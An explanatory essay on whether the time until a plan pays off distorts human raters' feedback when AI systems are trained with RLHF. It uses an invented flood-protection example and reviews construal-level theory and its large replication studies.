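# Does temporal distance distort human feedback on AI plans with long-run consequences?

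## What a rater is asked to judge when a plan pays off years later

Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. Raters compare or score a system's outputs, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more of what they prefer. Early work on language models applied this method to summaries and answers, which raters can largely judge by reading them. AI systems now also write plans, and a plan's worth depends on events that may be years away. Psychologists call the time between a judgment and the event temporal distance, and many hold that people think about distant events in broader, less detailed terms than near ones. If raters do the same, their judgments of long-run plans could be biased in a consistent direction, and training could pass that bias on to the AI system.

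### How human feedback trains a model

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, the language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

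Human judgment enters mainly at the middle step. A rater, a person who scores or compares outputs to produce training data, reads a request and two outputs and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pairwise comparison is simple but may hide how strong the preference was. Developers can recover some of this information by pooling many choices, since a pair that splits raters 90 to 10 looks different from one that splits them 55 to 45.

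The reward model gives each output a single number, its reward, which we can write r_A for output A and r_B for output B. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when A is ahead by 1, about 88% when A is ahead by 2, and about 27% when A is behind by 1. In training, the developer starts from the raters' known choices and searches for rewards that make those choices probable. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model puts A ahead by 1, the penalty is about 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, a gap of about 1 gives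 the lowest total penalty, so the reward model settles near that gap.

The formula limits what a reward model can learn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its main title with Lambert's book, explains that comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, because adding ten points to both rewards changes no probability. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) adds that the formula can represent only preferences that fit on one scale and are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The basic comparison also doesn't record the rater's reasons. One rater may choose A after weighing everything in it and another because they missed a difficulty on page four, but the two choices are identical as training data.

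In the last step, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to an earlier version of itself, which limits how far training can change it to raise the reward model's scores. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production teams also repeat the cycle with updated preference data and reward models, so a persistent habit among raters can enter the system more than once.

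### Two plans for one town

Suppose a town asks an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for a flood-protection plan. The agent drafts two. Plan A restores a wetland, which protects more of the town but requires the consent of forty landowners. Plan B raises an existing wall, which is easy to do but protects less. The figures below are invented scores out of ten. Desirability is how good the result would be, and feasibility is how easily the town can carry out the plan.

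| Plan | Measure | Desirability | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Restore the wetland, with forty consents | 8 | 4 |
| B | Raise the existing wall | 5 | 7 |

Plans A and B each total 12 points, so they tie if a rater weights desirability and feasibility equally, and a small change in weighting decides which one wins. With 60% of the weight on desirability, Plan A wins by 6.4 to 5.8. With 60% on feasibility, Plan B wins by 6.2 to 5.6.

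The request could come in two versions, with the benefits of either plan beginning next year in the first and in fifteen years in the second. The degree of protection, the number of landowners and the odds of success stay the same. If raters of the first version split evenly and raters of the second favor the wetland, the date has affected their judgment. A distance effect is a change in judgment that comes from moving the date of an outcome while everything else about it stays fixed.

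To compare the plans, a rater has to picture their outcomes, forecast them and value them. The picture can be concrete (forty kitchen-table conversations, a contractor's fence along the river) or abstract (a safer town). Construal-level theory, the main psychological account of distance, predicts that people picture later outcomes more abstractly. Many people also value an outcome less simply because it comes later, which psychologists call delay discounting. This is separate from abstraction, so a rater could picture an outcome in detail and still discount it heavily.

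Forecasting may be the hardest of the three jobs. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) observes that the usefulness of an AI system's advice often lies in its real-world consequences rather than in the text. A rater who judges before those consequences arrive gives what the paper calls foresight feedback, which rests on the rater's own forecast, and the text can influence that forecast. In the paper's human study, people shopped with the help of a chatbot trained on immediate ratings from a simulated judge. Their satisfaction averaged 3.74 out of 5 at first, then fell to 2.65 after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. Buyers learned this within the same session, so temporal distance had almost nothing to do with the drop. Raters can therefore misjudge consequences badly with almost no delay. A fifteen-year plan gives them the same problem on a larger scale, because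 most of what they know about the future wetland comes from the document they are rating.

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models choose between two options before the evidence is in. It collected 502 points in software and machine-learning projects where the work could go in two directions and the record later showed which was better. Fourteen models had to choose without seeing anything after the fork. They averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but only 21.0% when the justification emerged after substantial further work. Guessing would score 25%, because a model had to pick the right option in both orders of presentation. More reasoning made almost no difference for the two models retested with different amounts of it. Two human reviewers who saw summaries of what had happened agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of 172 clear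 judgments, though this somewhat overstates how easy it is to judge in hindsight, because forks with ambiguous outcomes had already been removed. The test used models rather than human raters, and it measured distance in steps of work rather than years. Still, it shows that two options can be nearly impossible to rank beforehand and easy to rank afterwards, and a rater comparing two sound-looking flood plans is in the same position.

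### How much of this work AI agents now do

The example is relevant because AI agents can now do more than give short answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress by "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an agent should complete with a given reliability, such as 50%. METR revised its measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Reporting on the revision in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents inside the company that carry out well-defined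 research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Performance on everyday work is much less even. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Faisal also cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used the companies' internal data to calculate real-world horizons at an 80% success rate of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, far shorter than METR's chart would suggest. Given these numbers, a town would be unwise to hand the whole job to an agent, but it could well ask one for a draft, which would shape the choices the council considers.

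A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long its consequences last. An agent may need an hour to write a plan that commits a town for decades. As horizons get longer, raters more often judge a whole course of action, with effects that begin long after the rating session has ended.

Developers can train agents on some long tasks without human judgment. In much of mathematics and coding, a program can check the result, so developers reward correct results directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A flood plan has both problems. People disagree about what counts as a good result, and nobody can check the plan against a flood that has not happened, so training has to rely on someone's judgment instead of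 the outcome.

The rater may be another AI model. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score whole agent runs, three AI judges score each run from 1 to 5, the median score decides which run in a pair wins, and human annotators audit a sample. Such arrangements reduce the number of human choices in the data, but the data may still reflect human habits, since people write the rubrics and AI judges have biases of their own.

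### The argument in five premises

The worry about temporal distance is an argument with several steps, and different evidence bears on each of them.

1. **Distance makes people represent outcomes more abstractly.** A rater of the fifteen-year version thinks of a safer town, where a rater of the next-year version thinks of forty signatures. This is the direct effect of distance.
2. **The abstract representation changes how people evaluate options.** In the flood case it would shift weight from feasibility to desirability, and so from the wall to the wetland. This is the downstream effect.
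3. **The change is an error.** Two judgments that differ cannot both be the best estimate of the same thing, but the difference alone does not reveal which one is off. The next-year raters may be the ones who fuss too much over signatures.
4. **The error survives in the reward model.** Slips that vary from rater to rater tend to cancel over many comparisons. A lean that most raters share does not cancel, though it may still be too small or too specific to a few requests for the reward model to pick up.
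5. **Training makes the error matter.** Optimization against the reward model has to change the plans that the AI system produces, and by enough to affect the people who use them. An agent might, for example, come to favor ambitious schemes with a thin account of whose consent they need.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about 33%. Even if an early premise fails, the feedback could still be flawed in other ways. If distance did not change how abstractly raters think, they could still undervalue the wetland because they discount late benefits, or overrate it because they misjudge the landowners. Those faults need other remedies. More concrete detail about the landowners might correct an abstract picture, but it would do little for a rater who cares less about what happens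 in fifteen years.

Premises 1 and 2 concern how large an effect is as well as whether it exists. Psychologists usually report the size as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose one group of raters gives the version of Plan A with benefits next year an average score of 6.0 out of 10, and a second group gives the fifteen-year version 6.4. If the standard deviation is 2 points, d is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2. If the raters had agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 1, the same 0.4-point difference would give a d of 0.4. Because the units cancel, researchers can use d to compare studies that use different scales.

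By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random rater from the fifteen-year group would score Plan A higher than a random rater from the next-year group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference is too small to notice by watching individual raters.

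## What construal-level theory says about distance and abstraction

The first two premises of the argument come from construal-level theory. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope proposed it in 1998 as an account of distance in time and later extended it to other kinds of distance. "Construal" is their term for how a person mentally represents something.

### Distance and construal level

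Psychological distance is how far something is from a person's direct experience of themselves, here and now. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes four kinds. Temporal distance separates now from the past or future, and spatial distance separates here from elsewhere. Social distance separates oneself from other people, especially people unlike oneself. Likelihood separates what is real or nearly certain from what may never happen. A long-term flood plan can be distant in all four ways to a rater who lives abroad, has little in common with the residents and doubts that the council will ever pay for it.

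Construal level is how abstractly a person represents something. A low-level construal is concrete and keeps details and context, while a high-level construal keeps only what the person takes to be essential. Soderberg and colleagues give the example of a slice of pie, which someone might think of as a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust or as dessert. In *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), Trope and Liberman distinguish construal from psychological distance. Distance concerns when, where, to whom and whether an event occurs, while construal concerns what occurs.

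They also offer two tests for ranking the features of an event. The first is centrality. A feature is higher-level if changing it changes the event more, so the speaker at a guest lecture is a higher-level feature than the room. The second is subordination. A feature is lower-level if it matters only when some other feature is already right. A convenient location matters only to people who find the lecture's topic interesting, whereas the topic matters wherever the lecture takes place. The ranking also depends on a person's goal. The size of a phone is incidental for someone who wants to call a friend but central for a pickpocket.

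The direct effect of distance is a higher construal level, and the downstream effect is the resulting change in evaluations, predictions and choices. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the direct effect with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest is likely to think of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the guest may be thinking about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. The downstream effect would appear if the guest gladly accepted a year ahead but would have hesitated over the same journey if invited the day before.

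### Why distance should make people think more abstractly

Abstract features are more likely than details to stay the same across times and places. Soderberg and colleagues give the example of asking someone to "play some music", which works almost anywhere because an mp3 or a guitar will do, whereas "play a CD" works only where people have CDs. Trope and Liberman apply the same reasoning to plans. Someone who intends to contact a friend next year can keep that intention even if the internet connection fails, but an intention to email her may have to be dropped on the day. It is therefore useful to keep the goal in mind for a distant event and decide on the means later.

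Thinking abstractly makes sense when details are unreliable, but the theory predicts that people think abstractly about distant events even when they know the details and the details will not change. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman offer what they call a speculative explanation. People usually learn the details of distant events late, and they can usually put off deciding until then. Distance and abstraction therefore occur together so often that distance alone comes to prompt abstraction. People overgeneralize this rule of thumb and apply it even where it serves no purpose. For example, the theory predicts that students will ignore the quality of the room for a guest lecture while the lecture is far off, even if they know which room it will be in and are almost sure that it won't change.

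The worry about raters depends on this overgeneralization. If people thought abstractly only because they lacked reliable details, they should judge two versions of a flood plan the same way when the details are identical.

### The Behavior Identification Form and the first experiment

To test the direct effect, researchers need to measure how abstractly someone is thinking. The most common measure is the Behavior Identification Form (BIF), which the psychologists Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989 to study stable differences between people. It lists 25 everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each, one about how a person does it and one about why. Respondents choose the description they prefer. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, list the items, which include these:

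| Action | Concrete description (how) | Abstract description (why) |
|---|---|---|
| Locking a door | Putting a key in the lock | Securing the house |
| Making a list | Writing things down | Getting organized |
| Paying the rent | Writing a check | Maintaining a place to live |
| Caring for houseplants | Watering plants | Making the room look nice |

Each abstract choice earns one point, so someone who picks the purpose every time scores 25.

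Liberman and Trope used the form in the first study of their 1998 paper. Their 32 participants worked with paper and pencil in a laboratory and imagined doing activities either "tomorrow" or "next year". They began by describing seven activities in their own words. The researchers classified each description as a purpose or a means by checking which word order made sense. For example, "broadening my horizons" is a purpose because "I broaden my horizons by reading a science fiction book" makes sense. "Flipping pages" is a means because it fits the reverse order, "I read a science fiction book by flipping pages". People who imagined next year gave more purposes and fewer means than people who imagined tomorrow.

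The participants then completed a BIF shortened to 19 actions. Liberman and Trope had dropped six, including joining the army and picking an apple, that they thought were a poor fit for these participants. Again, people who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions. Calderon and colleagues used the statistics in the 1998 paper to calculate an effect size of d = 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 1.66).

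That is a large effect by convention. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the next-year group would outscore a random person from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time. But the study was so small that the interval, roughly the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, is very wide. The figure would be 55% at the lower end, barely better than chance, and 88% at the upper end. The result supports an effect in the predicted direction but leaves its size very uncertain. When Calderon and colleagues repeated the test with 2,941 people, they got a d of only 0.08.

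Before their replication, Calderon and colleagues tested five measures of abstraction by asking people directly to imagine events in concrete or abstract terms, and only the BIF scores changed as expected. However, the BIF's abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer. When 300 people rated every description separately, they rated the abstract ones as more positive (d = 0.67). A higher score for next year could therefore mean that people think about it more abstractly, or that they prefer pleasant descriptions of it. The second reading is plausible, since Trope and Liberman themselves note that people are typically more positive about the distant future. The BIF also covers simple actions such as locking a door, which are very different from judging a document about flood protection.

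### Desirability, feasibility and the two flood plans

To make a prediction about the flood plans, we have to decide which of their merits are abstract. In their 2003 article, Trope and Liberman link desirability to the "why" of an action and feasibility to the "how", so they class desirability as high-level and feasibility as low-level. With a job offer, for example, the value of the job is why someone would pursue it, while the time and effort it takes are part of how.

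The subordination test supports the same conclusion, because few people care how hard it is to get tickets for a band they dislike. Trope and Liberman cite a study they ran with a colleague, in which they asked people how much each kind of information mattered to them. People's interest in how hard it was to get concert tickets depended more on the band's appeal than their interest in the band depended on how hard it was to get tickets.

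According to the theory, distance gives high-level features more weight and low-level features less. The wetland scored 8 for desirability and 4 for feasibility, and the wall scored 5 and 7. If w is the share of a rater's weight that goes to desirability and the rest goes to feasibility, then:

Wetland = 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

Wall = 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w

The wetland's lead, the difference between the two scores, is 6w − 3 points. It is zero when w is 0.5 and grows by 0.6 points each time w rises by 0.1. The theory doesn't give a value for w, but it predicts that w is higher among raters of the fifteen-year version than among raters of the next-year version. The wetland's score should therefore rise and the wall's should fall as the date gets further away. Liberman and Trope found this pattern in students' choices of course assignments, in another study in the same 1998 paper.

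The shift doesn't necessarily change which plan wins. If raters put 20% of the weight on desirability in the next-year version and 40% in the fifteen-year version, the wall wins both times, but its lead shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.6.

The prediction also depends on how raters see the forty consents. If their instructions ask whether the town can carry out the plan, ease of execution becomes relevant to their goal, and the theory no longer clearly implies that distance reduces its weight. Some raters may also see the landowners' agreement as part of what makes a plan good, just as a fair procedure is part of a good election. For them, consent would be closer to a high-level feature, and a later date might strengthen their objection to a plan that neglects it.

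### How abstraction differs from vagueness, ignorance and other effects of delay

Construal level describes how someone thinks about a text, not how vague the text is. A vague sentence, such as "the council will do something about the river", gives neither a means nor a purpose. An abstract representation drops some details but can also add meaning. Trope and Liberman point out that "having fun" conveys things that "playing ball" does not, such as that the activity is enjoyable and has something in common with a party. Similarly, someone who thinks of the wetland as "a safer town" leaves out the contractor's fence but keeps the project's purpose.

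Abstraction is also different from not knowing the details. A rater who never learned about the landowners can't take them into account, whether the plan is near or distant, and adding a paragraph about them would fix that. The theory is about a rater who has read that paragraph and gives it little weight.

Uncertainty is harder to separate from temporal distance, because the theory treats low likelihood as another kind of distance. Raters may assume that a plan for fifteen years from now is less likely to go ahead, so changing the date may change both distances. Stating the same odds in both versions helps, though raters may not believe them. Trope and Liberman also argue that people who think abstractly about a distant event may predict it with as much confidence as a near one, or more, because they overlook the complications that often make people doubt a forecast.

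Unlike abstraction, delay discounting favors neither plan if the benefits of both begin in the same year and a rater discounts them at the same rate, because it reduces both scores by the same proportion.

Optimism about the future can look like abstract thinking. An optimistic rater overestimates feasibility by expecting the forty consents to come easily. A rater who thinks abstractly may expect plenty of trouble but give it little weight. Trope and Liberman suggest that this underweighting could explain why people keep taking on too much after repeated bad experiences. Learning that projects are harder than expected changes few decisions if difficulty hardly affected them to begin with.

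The table below shows how each process would change the scores of a rater who starts with equal weights. The size of each change is invented.

| Effect of the later date | Wetland | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Abstraction: weight on desirability rises from 50% to 60% | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Discounting: both plans lose a fifth of their value | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Optimism: the wetland's feasibility looks like 6 instead of 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

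Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish abstraction from optimism, because a rater who only picks a winner would choose the wetland under both. Scoring each plan separately can, because abstraction would lower the wall's score and optimism would not.

Another possibility is that raters read distant plans less carefully. Trope and Liberman argue that inattention might explain why people neglect the details of distant events, but not why they neglect the broader purpose of near ones, though their theory predicts both.

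### Three hard cases

Suppose the agent's plan for a wetland in fifteen years runs to two hundred pages and specifies every bolt in the sluice gates. As with the lecture room, the theory implies that a rater could read and believe every page and still judge the plan mainly as a way to make the town safer, because the wetland is still distant. Yet Trope and Liberman also say that people can overcome the habit of thinking abstractly about a distant event when a procedure makes them work through it in full, as practice talks and simulated interviews do. Reading a long plan is somewhere between knowing a lecture room's number and rehearsing a talk, and the theory has no rule for deciding which it resembles more. This is a weakness, because a supporter of the theory could explain the result whether or not the detail changed the rater's judgment. It also matters in practice, because an AI agent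 can easily add more detail to a plan.

Readers can think about a near plan concretely even when its description is short. Construal-level theory predicts that readers of "Raise the wall by a meter next month" will imagine details it leaves out, such as trucks and a closed road, more than they would if the wall were to be raised in fifteen years. The theory's claim is always comparative, so people may think about some near events quite abstractly, as long as they would think about the same events more abstractly at a greater distance.

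In a third case, a plan includes a warning that without the wetland, brown water will rise through the ground floor of the primary school in fifteen years. The vivid wording encourages a concrete construal, while the date encourages an abstract one. According to the theory, construal also affects how distant an event seems. Trope and Liberman describe an experiment in which some people practiced spotting small letters and others practiced spotting the large letters that the small ones formed. Those who had practiced on the small letters judged a dental visit to be closer in time. A vivid passage might therefore make the flood feel nearer even though its date is the same. A strong response from raters to such a passage would not contradict the theory, but a distance effect measured with plain descriptions may not hold for plans with dramatic scenes.

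### What the theory leaves open

The theory doesn't specify whether distance adds weight to abstract features, removes it from concrete ones, or does both. Trope and Liberman's 2003 article describes both changes, and the calculation with w assumed both, since any weight added to desirability was taken from feasibility. But Soderberg and colleagues think the theory leaves this open, because it predicts only the relative weight of abstract and concrete features. They cite other researchers who argued in 2009 that people process abstract features at every distance and only their processing of concrete features changes.

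With a weight of 1 on each quality, both flood plans total 12. If distance raises the weight on desirability to 1.5, the wetland gets 16 and the wall 14.5. If it lowers the weight on feasibility to two-thirds, the wetland gets 10.7 and the wall 9.7. Both changes put 60% of the total weight on desirability, and the wetland wins either way, but the remedies may differ. Reminding raters of the practical obstacles makes most sense if they have lost sight of them, and is a less direct remedy if they still see the obstacles well enough but have come to care more about the goal.

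The theory also doesn't specify how much a given delay should matter. Trope and Liberman suggest that felt distance may grow quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly like a logarithm, and they cite research that found this pattern in people's estimates of future time. On a logarithmic scale, the felt difference between two delays depends on their ratio. Next year is about 365 times as far away as tomorrow, but fifteen years is only 15 times as far away as one year. The step from one year to fifteen would then be a little under half as large as the step from tomorrow to next year in the 1998 experiment. If abstraction follows felt distance, experiments that compare tomorrow with next year would overstate the effect for the two versions of the flood plan.

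Researchers don't know how the four kinds of distance combine. Trope and Liberman suggest that a change in one may have less effect when the event is already distant in another. Most people who rate a flood plan for an AI developer will be strangers to the town, so the date may matter less to them than it would to residents.

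## Whether distance makes people think more abstractly

For almost thirty years, psychologists have tested directly whether distance makes people think more abstractly. Small experiments usually found a noticeable effect. Large experiments have mostly found a much weaker effect or none, and in one, people thought less abstractly about distant things. How much of premise 1 is still credible depends on why the small experiments found a stronger effect.

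### The early experiments

Soderberg and colleagues combined the early work in two meta-analyses, one of distance's direct effect on how abstractly people think and one of its downstream effects. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. Their searches ended in November 2013 and found 267 eligible experiments in 106 papers. They also requested unpublished results through mailing lists and from individual researchers. An experiment qualified only if it changed how distant something was, for example by telling some people that a policy would start next month and others that it would start next year. They excluded studies that only asked people how distant an event felt, because they wanted to find out what distance causes.

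The 125 studies of the direct effect gave an average Hedges' g of 0.475 (95% confidence interval 0.405 to 0.545). Hedges' g is a version of Cohen's d that corrects for overestimation in small samples. The typical effect in social psychology is about 0.43. Sánchez and colleagues report that the same meta-analysis's average for temporal distance alone was 0.493. At that size, a random person thinking about the distant date would think more abstractly than one thinking about the near date about 64% of the time.

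The results varied far more than chance would produce, and the dates used in the experiments accounted for some of the variation. Effects tended to be larger when the near and distant dates were further apart, and when the near date was itself some way off, such as two weeks from now instead of tomorrow. The second pattern fits poorly with the idea that felt distance grows logarithmically, since moving the near date from tomorrow to two weeks away should then weaken the contrast. It also suggests that comparing one year with fifteen, as in the flood plans, might produce a larger effect than comparing tomorrow with next year. This evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants.

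Across all four kinds of distance, the effect averaged 0.511 in laboratory studies but only 0.145 in online studies. Soderberg and colleagues still concluded that it held up across researchers, settings and years.

### Why the early average is probably too high

Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, and researchers often don't write up experiments that found nothing. A meta-analysis of the available results will therefore overestimate the effect. Soderberg and colleagues found some evidence of this publication bias in the data for their meta-analysis. Sánchez and colleagues, whose team included one of its authors, later judged that its average effect was likely too high.

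Small samples make the problem worse. According to Calderon and colleagues, the median experiment on the direct effect had 70 participants. With 35 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if d is at least about 0.48. If journals published only the significant results from experiments of that size, the published average would be above 0.48 even if the true effect were 0.1. Publication bias could therefore produce an average like the meta-analysis's 0.475 from a very small effect, but this doesn't prove that the average is an artifact, because the meta-analysis did include null results and some larger studies.

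The number of successes is also suspicious. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will give a significant result if the effect is real. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the total number of participants needed for 80% power is roughly:

N = 31.4 / d²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.5 takes about 126 people, an effect of 0.2 takes 785, and an effect of 0.1 takes 3,140. With 70 people, even an effect of 0.475 would reach significance only about half the time, so many experiments of that size should find no significant effect. Calderon and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of the Soderberg data by Maier and colleagues, who found far more positive results than the studies' power could explain. After correcting for bias, they put the direct effect near zero.

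Their method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, fits many statistical models to the same results. Some models assume publication bias and others don't, and the final estimate gives more weight to the models that fit better. One sign of bias is a surplus of results just past the threshold for significance. Another is that small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones, as we would expect if small studies were published only when they happened to find a large effect.

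A correction like this can be too large. Small studies may find larger effects for reasons other than bias, for example because researchers run small experiments in the laboratory, where participants concentrate, and large ones online, where they may not. The gap between 0.511 and 0.145 could partly reflect such a difference, and a model that treats the whole gap as bias would remove some of the real effect. Sánchez and colleagues had already warned that small changes in the assumptions about publication bias can greatly change the corrected estimate.

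The reanalysis also pooled all four kinds of distance, so an average near zero could hide a small effect of time if the other three have no effect. New experiments are more informative than another correction because their results don't depend on guesses about which studies are missing.

The blog post *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (Replication Index, 2022) used statistical signs of bias in the old data to predict that a planned multilab study would find an effect below 0.2. The data came in over the next two years and matched the prediction. This gives some support to the view that the early results were inflated, though it doesn't validate the method of Maier and colleagues.

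### Larger experiments on time

Sánchez and colleagues list the earlier studies outside their own laboratory that changed psychological distance and then used the BIF questionnaire. Four of these varied how far in the future an event was: the 1998 experiment by Liberman and Trope, a study by Kane and colleagues, a doctoral dissertation by Darwent and an unpublished study by Bar-Anan. The table adds the two large preregistered tests, in which the researchers publicly committed to an analysis plan in advance. A positive effect means more abstract answers for the later date.

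| Study | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and Trope (1998) | 32 | 0.92 | 0.18 to 1.66 |
| Kane and colleagues (2012) | about 38 | 0.32 | −0.30 to 0.95 |
| Darwent (2012) | 150 | 0.34 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| Sánchez and colleagues | 485 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.46 |
| Bar-Anan (2009) | 897 | −0.18 | −0.32 to −0.05 |
| Calderon and colleagues | 2,941 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |

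The smallest study has by far the largest effect, and the two studies with more than 500 participants have the lowest estimates. Bar-Anan's participants gave more concrete answers for the distant date, the opposite of what the theory predicts. That result stayed unpublished, and omissions like this could make the theory look better supported than it is.

Sánchez and colleagues ran the most favorable of the large tests and took unusual care to make participants think about the date. Students at the University of California, Davis came into a laboratory and were asked to imagine their lives either one day or one year later. They saw that day's date, picked out the future date themselves and spent a full minute imagining before they filled in the 25-item form. The researchers excluded people who picked the wrong date or later misremembered the time frame.

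Students who imagined next year chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions, compared with 12.60 for those who imagined tomorrow (d = 0.276). Showing the form on one screen or several made no difference, although the team's pilot studies, which had given inconsistent results, had led them to expect an effect only on a single screen.

The intervals for Bar-Anan and for Sánchez and colleagues don't overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Both compared tomorrow with next year, but Bar-Anan used 13 actions and Sánchez and colleagues used all 25. The extra minute of imagining may also have contributed to the disagreement. Neither difference clearly explains why one effect was negative and the other positive.

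Evidence on the other kinds of distance was just as unsettled. In 2020, some of the researchers who later organized the multilab study tried to replicate an earlier experiment on likelihood and did not find its effect.

### The test in 78 laboratories

Calderon and colleagues designed the multilab study to determine whether the basic effect exists and how large it is. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before data collection began. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people. Most were students, with an average age of 21.6, and about 69% were women. Roughly two-thirds took part in a laboratory and the rest online.

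The team selected experiments in a way that gave the theory a fair chance. They excluded studies that other researchers had already failed to replicate or whose original results contradicted the theory and, on Liberman's advice, left out measures based on perception. For temporal distance, they chose the 1998 experiment from 15 suitable candidates because it was influential, and they worked from the original materials.

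Each participant took part in one of four experiments. In the experiment on time, 2,941 people read 19 actions with a date attached, such as "painting a room tomorrow" or "painting a room next year", and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. People given the near date chose the abstract description 9.09 times on average, and people given the distant date chose it 9.41 times, a difference of about one choice for every three people. The effect size was 0.08, which is 9% of the original study's 0.92, and its interval of 0.003 to 0.16 barely excludes zero.

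An experiment would need 4,927 participants to detect an effect of 0.08 with 80% power. None of the earlier experiments that the team examined came close to that number, and their median power for an effect this small was 5.1%, which is about the rate at which a test gives a false positive when there is no effect. The multilab study was nearly certain to detect an effect of 0.2 if one existed, so its result of 0.08 is strong evidence against the moderate effect reported in the early literature.

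The other three experiments used the same form with different kinds of distance:

- For spatial distance, participants imagined doing the activities after moving to a new place just outside their own city or in a distant city in their own country.
- For social distance, they imagined another person doing them. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, might read about Hannah, who is 26 and shares her interests, or Paul, who is 44 and does not.
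- For likelihood, they imagined helping a friend move, with either a 95% or a 5% chance that the move would happen.

| Distance | How different the two versions felt | Effect on abstraction (95% interval) | Effect after allowing for pleasant wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.98 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.12 |
| Spatial | 1.22 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.03 |
| Social | 1.58 | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 0.01 |
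| Likelihood | 1.98 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.03 |

Time is the only dimension with a detectable effect in the predicted direction, even though its two versions felt the least different. The likelihood versions felt about twice as far apart but hardly changed people's answers. This pattern is hard to explain if all four kinds of distance work through the same process, as the theory claims. The corrected effects in the last column average about 0.05, which is consistent with the near-zero figure from Maier and colleagues, although the effect for time is 0.12.

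### Pleasant descriptions

The last column corrects for the BIF's abstract descriptions sounding more positive than its concrete ones. Another 302 people compared the two descriptions of each action side by side and rated the abstract one as more positive (d = 0.75).

In the social experiment, people picked nicer descriptions for Hannah than for Paul. The nicer descriptions were usually the abstract ones, so people seemed to think about Hannah more abstractly. When Calderon and colleagues estimated the effect for equally pleasant descriptions, it fell from −0.27 to almost zero.

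Time worked differently. If people had chosen abstract descriptions of next year because they felt good about the future, the effect should have been largest on the items with the most flattering abstract option. It was smallest there. The team's model describes this with a simple formula. If v is how much more pleasant the abstract description is, measured in standard deviations, moving the date from tomorrow to next year changes the log-odds of an abstract choice by:

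0.22 − 0.15v

At v = 0, temporal distance raises a person's chance of choosing the abstract description from 50% to about 55%, equivalent to a d of 0.12 (interval 0.06 to 0.19). The shift is about half as large at v = 0.75 and disappears near v = 1.5. The pleasant wording therefore seems to have hidden part of the temporal effect rather than created it.

An estimate of 0.12 for the effect on abstraction is better than 0.08, but it applies to balanced items, and the BIF has few of them. It also assumes that the formula is linear across all the items. A form with neutral wording throughout would test the effect more directly. Calderon and colleagues mention research from 2023 in which a modified BIF may have produced larger and more reliable effects of time.

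### Different actions gave different results

Averaging across actions can hide opposite effects. In the multilab study, a later date reliably raised abstract choices on five of the 19 actions, reliably lowered them on five and had no clear effect on nine. This is some evidence against the theory that distance changes a person's general way of thinking. If it did, most actions should have shifted in the same direction, though not necessarily by the same amount.

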